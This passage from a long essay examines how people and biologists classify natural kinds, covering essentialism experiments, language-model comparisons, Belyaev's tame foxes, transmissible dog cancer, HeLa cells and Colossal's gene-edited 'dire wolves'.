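Hampton and his colleagues suspected that people asked about both typicality and membership give different answers because repeating an answer feels unhelpful. So in their second experiment, they asked 48 other Princeton students only one question each, and the gap between typicality and membership disappeared. A third rated typicality, a third said whether the animal was "more likely to be" one kind or the other, and a third said whether it was "more of" one or the other.

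In their third experiment, the researchers asked 93 students at the University of Georgia as directly as possible whether the animal had changed kind. Each student chose a category for the animal before its change and again after it. The students chose the new category 84% of the time, although the researchers had expected the direct question to make them reluctant to say that a hummingbird had become a bee. Another group, who read the same stories without the sentence about offspring, chose the new category 95% of the time. They were also more confident after the change (4.4 out of 5) than before it (4.0).

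The table shows how many students consistently followed each pattern. Students in the last column are also counted in the one before it, and students who fitted no pattern are counted only in the total.

| Experiment | Students | Went by looks and behaviour | Any essentialist pattern | Rips's exact pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: typicality and membership together | 32 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| 2: "more likely to be" | 16 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
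| 2: "more of" | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 3: offspring mentioned | 46 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| 3: offspring not mentioned | 47 | 46 | 1 | 0 |

Strict essentialist answers were therefore rare, and their number depended heavily on the task. It isn't clear why they fell so far between the first experiment and the third, because the university, the format and the questions all changed. The researchers favour an explanation close to Boyd's property clusters. If an animal now buzzes and lives like a bee, the processes inside it have presumably become bee-like too, and that may matter more in classifying it than its offspring do. They concede that the answers also fit a simpler explanation, that students picked the most useful name for something that looked like a bee.

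I would be cautious about one further inference. 

The stories don't mention genes, and only one sentence, about offspring, suggests that anything inside the animal has stayed the same. The results show how readily people accept that an animal has become a different kind when they know so little about its insides, but they don't show that people would ignore a DNA test. The stories also change looks and behaviour together, so we can't tell from them how people would classify an animal that changed only its behaviour, as the dog-like cat in effect does.

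The speed of a change can matter as well. Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, showed 62 students drawings of Tristals, imaginary aliens contaminated by a spaceship's exhaust fumes. Students who saw an intermediate stage of the change were more likely to say that the changed creatures were still Tristals than students who saw only the beginning and the end, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

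We would expect this if people classify by resemblance, because the intermediate stage links the two ends. Pothos and his colleagues argue that essentialism predicts the reverse. Species evolve gradually over generations, so a gradual change should suggest a new essence, whereas a snake that suddenly sheds its skin is still a snake. In their experiments with earth creatures, the results fit the essentialist prediction better. Perhaps people reason about essences mainly when they already know something about the kind of creature.

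### Salmon with other animals' genes

Genetically modified food is a more familiar case than a contaminated hummingbird. Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, asked 68 psychology students to imagine buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken from a reputable shop and then reading on the packaging that it had been altered. It looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. The students then said whether it was an apple, a salmon and so on.

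| What the packaging said | Answers of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Purified | 98.0% |
| Genetically modified, with no further detail | 96.0% |
| About half its genes from the same broad group, such as other fish | 57.0% |
| Nearly all its genes from the same broad group | 44.0% |
| About half its genes from outside that group | 52.5% |
| Nearly all its genes from outside that group | 47.5% |

The percentages combine all four foods, but Braisby describes the salmon results the same way. In about half of the answers, people still called it a salmon when nearly all its genes came from animals other than fish. He finds this remarkable, given that humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA. It also fits poorly with Barton and Komatsu's findings on horses, which people classified by their chromosomes.

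Braisby acknowledges that his question called the fish a salmon before asking whether it was one, and that a result near 50% may mean only that people were unsure. A student might also have reasoned that if a fish still looks and tastes like salmon, it must have kept the genes that matter.

This kind of uncertainty is useful for testing another of Putnam's ideas, the division of linguistic labour. Putnam relied on other people to tell elms from beeches. Similarly, someone who thinks that genes make a salmon a salmon should defer to biologists but has no such reason to defer to shoppers. Braisby told 90 students what "most biologists" thought of the modified food and told another 62 what "most shoppers" thought. The next table shows the percentage of answers that still called the food by its usual name.

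| Modification | Biologists said yes | Biologists said no | Shoppers said yes | Shoppers said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 87.5% | 24.4% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Half its genes from the same broad group | 85.8% | 23.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| Half its genes from outside that group | 62.9% | 27.3% | 44.3% | 31.2% |

The biologists' opinion moved the answers by 63, 63 and 36 percentage points, more than twice as much as the shoppers' opinion, which moved them by 23, 26 and 13. Shoppers have no special knowledge of genes, so their influence suggests that part of the deference to biologists was ordinary conformity.

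People also did not always defer to biologists. When biologists said that a food with half its genes from outside its category still belonged to it, 37% of answers contradicted them. One student would accept a biologist's judgment that something was a fruit, but not a judgment that it wasn't. Another wrote that the apple we eat is defined by how it looks and tastes to non-experts, not by biologists. This evidence suggests that people defer to experts more readily when the experts agree with what they already think.

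### Tibby is a cat, and Tibby is not a cat

Keil and Rips changed one animal at a time, whereas Putnam's robot cats involve a discovery about a whole kind. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, tested both kinds of case. They gave 28 London undergraduates, and then another 37, stories about a pet cat called Tibby. In one, scientists discover that parasites in cats' fur make the miaowing noise. In another, a vet finds that Tibby alone is a robot controlled from Mars. In a third, scientists find that all cats, including Tibby, are such robots. The students read similar stories about water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks, and marked a series of statements true or false.

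Putnam and Kripke both hold that Tibby is still a cat if all cats turn out to be robots, but that she was never a cat if she is the only robot. When the discovery covered the whole kind, students mostly agreed that the kind exists. They accepted "cats do exist", or its equivalent for another kind, and rejected the opposite in 88% of cases in the first experiment and 87% in the second. They agreed less often that Tibby, or her equivalent, still belonged to the kind, doing so in only 58% and 76% of their pairs of answers. When Tibby alone was a robot, 46% and 47% of the pairs matched the philosophers' view that she was not a cat.

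Many of the other answers look like contradictions. When the whole kind turned out to be different, students marked "Tibby is a cat" and "Tibby is not a cat" both true in 31% of cases and both false in 15%. When only the individual turned out to be different, the figures were 34% and 20%. In the second experiment, 27 of the 37 students said that nobody could give such answers and be consistent, but this belief made no detectable difference to how often they gave them.

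Braisby and colleagues think the students were using "cat" in more than one sense. One sense covers the creatures we have always called cats and another covers only feline mammals, so Tibby can be a cat in the first sense but not the second. However, the wording of the negative statement may have exaggerated the effect. The full statement was that Tibby is not a cat, "though she is a robot controlled from Mars", and a student who noticed mainly that she was a robot might have marked the whole thing true.

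### Letting people give both answers

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe let people say that a word applies in one sense but not in another. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth. In one version it looked like water, gold or a tiger but had a different inner nature, and in the other it looked different as well. About the liquid, for example, people could answer that it was water, that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was water but ultimately also a sense in which it was not truly water.

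| Same appearance, different inner nature | In one sense yes, in another no | Simply yes | Simply no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |

For each of the three, only a minority gave Putnam's own answer, a flat no. But when the Twin Earth substance or animal also looked different, most people gave a flat no, from 69% for gold to 81% for water. Appearance therefore affected their answers even when they knew the inner nature was different.

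Tobia and colleagues suggest that people have two sets of criteria for membership in a natural kind, one based on observable features and the other on the deeper properties that cause them, and that people can classify something by either set. They compare natural kinds to the concept "artist". People say that there is a sense in which someone who paints only for money is an artist, but that ultimately he is not truly one.

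A rival explanation is that people weigh everything on a single scale and use the double answer, "in a sense it is and in a sense it is not", to mean "sort of". Someone might say that a man who is five foot eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, though height is the only criterion. Tobia and colleagues propose testing whether people do talk this way. In a follow-up, 182 people rated each half of the double answer separately, and the results give the two-criteria account only modest support. For things with the familiar appearance, average agreement was 4.7 for "in a sense it is" and 4.4 for "in a sense it is not", on a scale where 4 is neutral.

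If people have two sets of criteria, the situation should affect which they use when they must choose. In an experiment with 456 people, participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under a town's rule about home pools than under a university's rule about supplying water for science tests. Results were similar for gold and tigers.

The researchers then tested a more realistic case with 150 people online and 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale. In the story, a laboratory alters the genes of salmon so that the fish grow all year round. They look and taste the same as ordinary salmon, but the laboratory reports that they do not belong to the same scientific category. Both groups were more inclined to call the fish salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. The graduate students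 took longer to answer but gave similar answers, so carelessness probably does not explain the result.

The effect was small, since the setting accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings online and 6.5% among the graduate students. The story also gave participants the scientific verdict. Still, people changed their answers depending on the purpose of the question, in line with the purpose rule for flea treatments and park leads.

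### How essentialists reply

Braisby and colleagues accept that no survey could show whether cats have an essence. They dispute only the claim that ordinary speakers share Kripke and Putnam's intuitions. Essentialists have defended that claim in several ways.

One defence is that people often use words loosely. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although they call salt water "water" and don't usually call tea that. This seems to show that something other than chemistry decides what people call water. Critics answered that "water" is ambiguous in everyday use, so Malt's participants may have been confused about which meaning she intended. Loose usage could likewise explain why someone calls a modified fish a salmon at a market stall. But it explains the Tibby results less well, because the statements used there closely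 followed examples that Kripke and Putnam had offered as ordinary usage. Tobia and colleagues add that people also give the double answer about a mother who feels nothing for her children, and there is surely a literal sense in which she is a mother.

Another defence treats the essence as a placeholder: people believe that an animal has an essence without knowing what it is. They may then take a complete change in looks and behaviour as evidence that the essence has changed too, so a student who says that the hummingbird has become a bee could still be an essentialist. The psychologist Susan Gelman also allows a weaker form of essentialism, on which people may think that different horses have the underlying quality to different degrees. These replies make the hypothesis harder to refute but less informative. If the essence can change whenever the animal's behaviour does, essentialism no longer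 predicts that people will still call the contaminated bird a bird, and it becomes hard to distinguish from the property-cluster account.

Essentialists who thought that Braisby and colleagues had failed to test Putnam's theory ran two experiments of their own and concluded that people do believe in an essence that determines what a word refers to. But in three later experiments, some of the same researchers found that people treated both appearance and underlying nature as central, and judged new samples by degrees, according to their similarity to familiar ones. Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that hidden features influence people's judgments, but little support for the view that most people go by hidden features alone.

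### Asking language models the same questions

Language models learn words largely from text, so psychologists have used them to study whether essentialist answers require experience of animals. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave transformation stories to two early models, GPT-3 and BLOOM. A thing's purpose affected the models' answers most, followed by its material and then its appearance. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that people pass on essentialist beliefs through language.

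*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) includes models' answers to Keil's stories. In one answer, the altered raccoon was still a raccoon because of its genetic makeup, but the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. The older children in Keil's study made the same two judgments. In another answer, the animal was both a skunk and a raccoon, depending on the definition, which resembles the double answer that Tobia and colleagues offered participants.

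Keil's stories are famous, so a model's training data may include them and their answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows why this matters. It compared people's ratings of 30 published moral scenarios with those of four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, and found good agreement. When the researchers changed a few words so that the meaning changed, people's ratings moved much more than the models' ratings, especially those of the two GPT models. For example, the models rated both setting traps for cats and setting traps for rats as unethical. These models are old by late 2026, but it is still difficult to test a model on stories that may be in its training data.

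*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) also compares models with people, covering more than 40 models and 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models broadly agreed with people about which items belong together, but did poorly on typicality, which Rips had contrasted with membership. Such a model could group robins and penguins together as birds without reflecting people's sense that a robin is the better example.

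## Foxes that act like dogs and a cancer with a dog's genome

In some real cases, the criteria conflict almost as much as they do in the psychologists' invented case of a hummingbird that became a bee. Geneticists in Siberia have bred foxes that wag their tails at people and lick their hands, although all their ancestors were foxes. Dogs in many countries catch a cancer from one another during mating, and its cells descend from a dog and carry a dog's genome, although the cancer is only a lump of tissue. The foxes and the cancer give nearly opposite results on the five criteria.

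| Case | Descent | Genome | Anatomy | Behaviour | Social role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tame fox living in a house | fox | fox | fox, sometimes with doglike features | mostly dog | dog |
| Transmissible dog cancer | dog | dog, much rearranged | tumour | grows and spreads | disease |

### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the fox experiment in Novosibirsk in 1959. Lyudmila Trut, whom he recruited as she was finishing her studies in Moscow, ran it day to day and continued it after he died in 1985. Trut recalled in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that he told her at their first meeting, "I want to make a dog out of a fox."

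Belyaev wanted to explain why domestic animals of different species resemble one another. Many have white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, and many breed outside their wild relatives' breeding season. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that our ancestors had mainly kept the tamest animals and that the other traits were by-products. Genes that make an animal less fearful act on its hormones and brain chemistry, which also influence how its body develops. If he was right, breeding foxes only for tameness should eventually produce white patches and floppy ears.

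Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the procedure. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. By the 1990s the staff typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, and most of the animals lived in cages and met people only briefly, so that any growing tameness would be inherited and not taught. From the age of one month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly. At seven or eight months the staff put every fox in a class:

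- Class III foxes fled from people or bit when handled.
- Class II foxes let people pet them but showed no friendly response.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people.
- Class IE, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. The staff had to add this class in the sixth generation.

The elite made up 2% of the foxes in that sixth generation, 18% in the tenth and 35% in the twentieth. Their share was 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, and still about 70% in 2017, after 58 generations.

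To test whether the tameness was inherited, Trut moved embryos between tame females and females from a line the institute had bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive female growled at her tame foster pups for running to greet people, picked them up by the neck and threw them back in the nest.

Trut thought that the foxes would still need close contact with people to become fully doglike, and in 1974 she moved into a small house on the farm with an elite fox called Pushinka. After a difficult first week, Pushinka lay at her feet, played at stealing treats from her pocket and waited at the door for her. One evening Pushinka ran at a night guard and barked like a guard dog. Trut never saw her do it again, but took it as decisive proof of doglike loyalty. That single incident seems weak evidence of loyalty, though the months of ordinary companionship are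 harder to dismiss.

Pushinka had the social role of a pet dog. Most of her relatives had the role of farm animals, since the institute paid for much of the work by selling the pelts of foxes it culled. When it lost that income in the 1990s, it had to reduce the herd from 700 to 100. Foxes with much the same inherited temperament could therefore be classed by social role as "dog" or "livestock", depending on whether they lived inside the farmhouse or outside it.

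### Whether tameness brought the floppy ears

Trut reported that physical changes began in the eighth to tenth generations. White patches came first, often as a star on the forehead, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. Shorter legs and tails, underbites and overbites appeared after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits stayed rare, occurring in between a few foxes per hundred and a few per ten thousand. Other changes were more general. Tame pups opened their eyes a day early and began to fear new things at nine weeks or later instead of six, which gave them more time to get used to people. The tame foxes' stress hormone levels fell to little more than half those of a control group within 12 generations, and had halved again by about the thirtieth.

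For decades biologists cited these results as the best evidence that selection for tameness causes the domestication syndrome. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argued that the evidence was much weaker than it looked because the experiment's first foxes were already far from wild. Breeders on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, opened the first fox farm in 1887. They chose animals for their coats, and experts of the time linked docility with better breeding. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. Geneticists later confirmed the connection by testing mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, in 24 of the experiment's foxes. All 24 matched Canadian lines.

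Some foxes on the Canadian farms already had white patches, brown mottling or, occasionally, floppy ears before Belyaev began, and photographs from 1922 show friendly foxes there. Lord and colleagues proposed that a trait should count as part of the syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is significantly more common in the selected animals, and correlates with tameness across individuals. They collected the published trait rates for the foxes.

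| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes | Known earlier in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | yes |

Floppy ears, the famous example, are about equally common in the selected and unselected foxes. White patches and curled tails are more common in the selected population, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing that the tamer foxes within it were more likely to have them. They also pointed out that both populations were small and descended from few founders, so chance alone could have made a trait common in one and rare in the other. Even for white patches, which are twelve times as common in the selected population, nobody can say how much of the difference is due to chance without comparing several separately bred lines of each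 kind.

The Novosibirsk group replied in a later review, *The Fox Domestication Experiment and Dog Evolution* (Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues, 2021). They accept that the foxes had gone through about 50 years of "proto-domestication" on farms, with unconscious selection for behaviour, but deny that this had made them tame. When they surveyed Soviet farms, about 30% of the foxes were markedly aggressive towards people, 20% were fearful and 40% alternated between the two. The founders came from the remaining 10%. Tail-wagging at people first appeared in the fourth generation. Other new behaviours included following people and competing for their attention. Kukekova (2012) likewise wrote that farm foxes had mostly stayed fearful or aggressive after a century in captivity.

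The reply is persuasive about behaviour. The Canadian photographs may well be genuine, but Frank was selling foxes and had good reason to pose with the friendliest, so the photographs are weak evidence about the average fox. Lord and colleagues can still argue that selection only spread a friendliness that a few foxes already had, which would explain why the change was so fast. That seems compatible with most of what the Novosibirsk group observed.

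The reply is weaker on anatomy. Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues say that different traits often appear in the same litter or the same fox, particularly in the tamest families, which suggests a common genetic cause. They also see no reason to expect every domesticated species to show every trait. Both points are reasonable, but by their own figures, about 10% of tame foxes had curled tails in the 1970s, and only 2 to 5% do now, after four more decades of selection. If tameness produces curled tails, we would expect the share to have risen or at least held steady.

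Skull measurements also give the critics some support. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared wild foxes, unselected farm foxes and tame ones. The wild skulls differed more from both farmed groups than the farmed groups did from each other, so much of the change probably came before 1959, though the samples were small. Other biologists objected to the three tests. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the tests too restrictive, since they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied that supporters of the syndrome had still not produced enough data to show that it exists.

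### Why biologists disagree about "domesticated"

The dispute also showed that biologists had no agreed test for whether the foxes were domesticated. Lord and colleagues noticed that one common argument was circular. Its proponents counted the foxes as domesticated because they had the syndrome, then cited them as proof that domestication produces the syndrome. Lord and colleagues added that if behaviour is the test, the Canadian farmers had arguably domesticated the foxes before Belyaev started.

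Definitions of domestication differ over what sort of change is required. The zoologist Edward Price defined it as the process by which captive animals adapt to people and to the environment people provide, and he included changes within a single lifetime. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, objects that every captive animal goes through such changes. It cites a newer definition that requires a population to change genetically under human supervision. A wild fox cub raised by hand has begun to be domesticated under Price's definition but not under the newer one.

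In 2025 Lord, Elinor Karlsson and their colleagues proposed a definition that leaves out human intentions. A population is domestic if it has evolved to fit a way of life associated with people and can no longer thrive without it. Brookshire (2025), in *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common*, reports that this definition includes dogs, maize, sewer rats and bedbugs but excludes horses, cows and honeybees, which manage well enough on their own. Other scientists gave her different definitions. The ecologist Chris Schell requires people to have selected the animals for desirable traits. The biologist Carlos Driscoll requires a population to have become genetically different under human influence. Belyaev's view that tameness is the defining trait provides a fourth test.

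| Test for "domestic" | Ordinary farm foxes | Belyaev's tame foxes | Horses | Bedbugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tameness (Belyaev) | mostly no | yes | yes | no |
| People selected them for desirable traits (Schell) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Genetic change under human influence (Driscoll) | yes | yes | yes | probably |
| Cannot thrive without people (Lord and Karlsson) | unknown | probably | no | yes |

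The "probably" for the tame foxes is based on Trut's remark that several escaped for days, all came back, and they would most likely have died in the wild. The tests give fairly consistent results for these foxes but not for horses, which most people would have expected to be the clearer case.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Lord and Karlsson want to study how living near people shapes evolution, and for that a bedbug is as good an example as a spaniel. Someone studying how people bred useful animals needs to include horses but has little reason to include bedbugs. The evolutionary biologist Eben Gering told Brookshire that biologists already have a term for species that depend on people, "obligate synanthrope", and that moving bedbugs into "domestic" would make decades of existing papers confusing. This is a good practical objection even if the new definition is clearer, because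 researchers have already used the word in thousands of studies.

None of the four tests could show that the foxes are dogs, since an animal can be domestic without being a dog. Trut, who spent her working life on Belyaev's plan, says the animal that jumps into her arms and nuzzles her face is a fox, not a dog. The ancestors of wolves and foxes separated about 10 million years ago, according to National Geographic. Trut and her colleagues found that several stretches of fox DNA linked to tameness correspond to stretches involved in the domestication of dogs. This makes the foxes' history similar to that of dogs in one respect, but the foxes still have no dog ancestors.

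### A cancer that outlived its dog

Canine transmissible venereal tumour usually grows on a dog's genitals. It spreads when cancer cells move from one dog to another during mating and go on dividing. Most well-known contagious cancers start instead with a virus, which infects a new host and turns that host's own cells cancerous. Novinsky first transferred the disease experimentally in the 1870s, but it took much longer to establish what was being passed on. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* explains that tumours from different dogs have the same rearranged chromosomes and the same stray piece of DNA in front of a gene called c-myc. Genetic markers confirm that the tumours form a single lineage, which has now reached at least 90 countries.

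That lineage began in one dog. Most cancers die with their host, but cells from this one had already spread to another dog, and their descendants are still spreading. *The changing global distribution and prevalence of canine transmissible venereal tumour* calls it the oldest and most prolific line of mammalian body cells known. The tumour rarely kills a healthy adult. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, it typically grows and then stalls or shrinks, which leaves the dog able to pass it on.

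Estimates of when the founder lived vary. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts it about 11,000 years ago, *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives 4,000 to 8,500 years, and *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor*, a study of cases at a Brazilian veterinary hospital, gives about 6,000. Geneticists get such dates by dividing the number of mutations in a lineage by the rate at which it accumulates them. No one measured that rate over those thousands of years, so they have to assume one, and if the true rate was twice as high, the tumour is half as old. But all three estimates make the tumour thousands of years older than any living dog.

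The tumour belongs on the dog family tree near the Alaskan Malamute, to which its founder was related. In one sense it is closer to its founder than any puppy could have been, because it started with all of the founder's DNA, while a puppy gets only half of its DNA from each parent. It has since changed a good deal. Its cells have 57 to 59 chromosomes instead of a normal dog's 78, probably because small chromosomes fused together. A geneticist would recognise it as a dog from its DNA sequence but might not from its chromosome count alone.

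Even the cancer's descent is not quite simple. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, have their own small genome. The mitochondrial study sequenced 449 of these genomes from tumours around the world and found that the cancer had replaced its mitochondria with those of its hosts at least five times. The replacements may have helped it survive, since its mitochondria could otherwise have accumulated harmful mutations. They also mean that the kind of test that traced Belyaev's foxes to Canada, if used on the tumour, would identify the family of a dog that once caught the disease rather than the family of the dog in which it began.

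Researchers have also grown the tumour in wolves, coyotes and foxes. A laboratory that tested an infected fox's tumour would correctly report dog DNA, and an owner who read only the report might conclude the fox was a dog.

### The proposal to call HeLa a species

Biologists have argued about a similar human case. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer without her knowledge, and the cells kept dividing after she died that year. Laboratories worldwide still grow them under the name HeLa. In 1991 the evolutionary biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa had become a new single-celled species, which they named *Helacyton gartleri*. They argued that the cells had a different number of chromosomes from human cells, reproduced independently and had their own habitat in laboratory cultures. HeLa also contaminated and overran other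 cell cultures.

Few biologists adopted the name. One objection is that HeLa's chromosomes are unstable, so cultures in different laboratories have diverged and it is hard to say what the species would consist of. Another is that the cells live only where people feed them and keep them warm. A third is that HeLa came from a human being, so a classification based strictly on ancestry has to put it on the human branch. Van Valen and Maiorana instead placed it in a new family, separate from the human one.

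Some of these objections are weaker against the dog cancer than against HeLa. The dog cancer has kept many of the same chromosomal rearrangements across the world, and it spread for thousands of years without a laboratory. If biologists were willing to call any mammal's cancer a species, it would be the stronger candidate. But the objection about descent applies equally to both. We must either accept that the tumour is an unusual dog or deny that ancestry settles what a thing is.

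### What the two rules leave out

A rule that classified animals as dogs by their behaviour alone would include the fox Pushinka but exclude many dogs. Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues cite a study in which most African village dogs ran away from the experimenter and only about 4% came closer. On the fox farm's scale, the dogs that ran would be in Class III. Requiring an animal's parents to be dogs as well would exclude Pushinka, but the behaviour test would then add nothing useful, because the puppy of two dogs is a dog however it behaves.

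A rule that whatever has a dog's genome is a dog excludes every fox but counts the tumour as a dog, along with a drop of dog's blood. Nobody notices the problem with blood because people ask "is it a dog?" about whole animals, and the rule's author would have taken that for granted. One could add that a part of a dog is not a dog. This excludes the blood, but it excludes the tumour less clearly, because the tumour has a different genome from the dog it is growing on, and the dog it was once part of died thousands of years ago.

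So the clause needs a condition about bodies. It might require a whole animal's body with a dog's genome in its cells, or it might require that the thing grew from an embryo with a dog's genome. Both wordings exclude the tumour and include every living dog, even a cloned one. But they give different results for the imaginary cat whose DNA a laboratory replaced with a dog's. It counts as a dog under the first wording, because it has a whole body and a dog's genome, but not under the second, because it grew from a cat embryo. Someone who wrote the clause with only tumours in mind would have had no reason to prefer either wording.

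## The gene-edited wolves presented as dire wolves

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company in Dallas, announced that it had cloned three pups from grey wolf cells. Its scientists had edited the cells' DNA to resemble that of the dire wolf, a large predator that died out in North America about 13,000 years ago. This is similar to replacing all of a cat's DNA with a dog's, which nobody can do, but on a far smaller scale. The company called the pups dire wolves and said they were the first animals brought back from extinction. Most outside biologists who commented called them grey wolves. By December 2026 there were five pups, and the two sides still disagreed.

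The two versions of the genome rule gave different results for the laboratory cat, but they give the same result for these wolves because Colossal edited the cells before making embryos from them. It is still unclear how much of the genome has to match.

### Twenty edits in 2.3 billion bases

Colossal recovered dire wolf DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone. According to *Reviving the Dire Wolf?* (Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant’Ana, 2025), the scientists used this DNA as a template for rewriting short stretches of DNA in cells from a grey wolf's blood, but put no ancient DNA into the cells. The scientists then moved the nuclei of the edited cells into dog eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, and implanted the embryos in dogs. An egg supplies nearly all of an embryo's mitochondria, so the kind of test that traced Belyaev's foxes to Canada would probably identify these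 pups as dogs.

Colossal reports a total of 20 edits across 14 genes in a document on conservation guidelines. Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, repeat those numbers, while the review *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* (2026) swaps them, giving 14 sites and 20 genes. The review also notes that the project had produced no peer-reviewed papers and the company had not published details of most of the genes. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the company to know what it changed. According to Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*, the company says that 15 of the 20 edits match dire wolf sequences.

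The best figures for comparison come from the company's own scientists and their collaborators. In *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf*, Gedman, Morrill Pirovich and colleagues (2025) reconstructed about 2.31 billion bases of the dire wolf genome and found 14,569,091 differences from the grey wolf genome they had started with. If each edit counts as one difference, the 15 matching edits removed about one difference in every 970,000.

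The edits make up 0.0002% of the roughly 12 million differences that the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) counts between dire wolves and gray wolves in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"*. Coyne mistakenly describes this figure as the edits' share of the dire wolf genome, but that share is even smaller.

When The Free Press asked Ben Lamm, Colossal's chief executive, whether the pups had all the DNA of the original dire wolves, he answered "ninety-nine point five percent". Scientific American reports the same figure for the similarity between dire wolves and ordinary grey wolves, so an unedited grey wolf would match dire wolves just as closely.

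Counting differences can also mislead in the other direction. Most of the 14.6 million differences probably have little visible effect, and a few well-chosen edits might change an animal's body more than a million others. Colossal can reasonably say that it chose its edits for their effects, but whether those edits are enough to make a dire wolf depends on what a species is.

### Interbreeding, ancestry and form

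Biologists use several definitions of a species, and three of them matter most here.

| Species concept | What puts animals in the same species | Result for Colossal's wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding, or "biological" | Their populations can breed together and have fertile young | Probably grey wolves, but untested |
| Shared ancestry, or "phylogenetic" | They belong to the same line of descent | Grey wolves |
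| Form, or "morphological" | They have the same distinctive bodies | Disputed |

Nobody can test whether the pups could breed with dire wolves, because dire wolves are extinct. The pups can't breed with one another either. All five have male (XY) chromosomes because both donor wolves were male, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026). One pup, Khaleesi, has outwardly female anatomy but no working ovaries. Colossal plans to engineer fertile females, but if a pack bred successfully, that would show only that its members belonged to the same species, as members of an ordinary grey wolf pack do. Mating one of the animals with a grey wolf would be more informative. Their young would probably be fertile, since Colossal made only 20 edits, and the interbreeding concept would then classify the pups as grey wolves.

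A case from Brazil shows how much this concept depends on fertility. In 2021 a vehicle hit an odd-looking dark canid in the city of Vacaria. Szynwelski, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Hybridization in Canids*, found that she had 76 chromosomes, halfway between a dog's 78 and a pampas fox's 74. Her mitochondrial DNA came from a pampas fox mother, and several of her genes had one version from each species. The researchers concluded that her father was a dog, although the two species belong to different genera and their lineages separated about 6.7 million years ago. This hybrid does not make dogs and pampas foxes one species, because the concept requires fertile offspring and nobody knows whether she was fertile. But if such distant relatives can produce a healthy animal, dire wolves and grey wolves might also have done so without being one species. Dire wolves may themselves have originated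 from a similar cross. In Gedman and colleagues' best model, about 61% of their ancestry comes from a wolf-like lineage and 39% from one grouped with South American canids, the branch that includes the pampas fox.

The pups are easier to classify by ancestry. Perri and colleagues (2021), in *Dire wolves were the last of an ancient New World canid lineage*, estimated that the dire wolf's line split from those of living canids about 5.7 million years ago. Gedman and colleagues put the split at about 4.5 million years ago, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 5.8 million that includes the earlier estimate. On either date, all the pups' recent ancestors were on the grey wolf's side of the split.

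Davinack and Daniels accuse the company of "lineage–genome conflation", meaning that it treats reconstructing some genetic features as recovering a line of descent. They compare the pups with an imaginary dire wolf embryo frozen since the Ice Age, which would be a dire wolf because dire wolves had produced it. On their view, even a complete dire wolf genome assembled from sequence data in a laboratory would not continue the old lineage. Some people will find that too strict, for the same reason that they would call a perfect copy of Tibbles a cat. But Colossal's wolves are far from perfect copies, so critics can deny that they are dire wolves without relying on this strict view.

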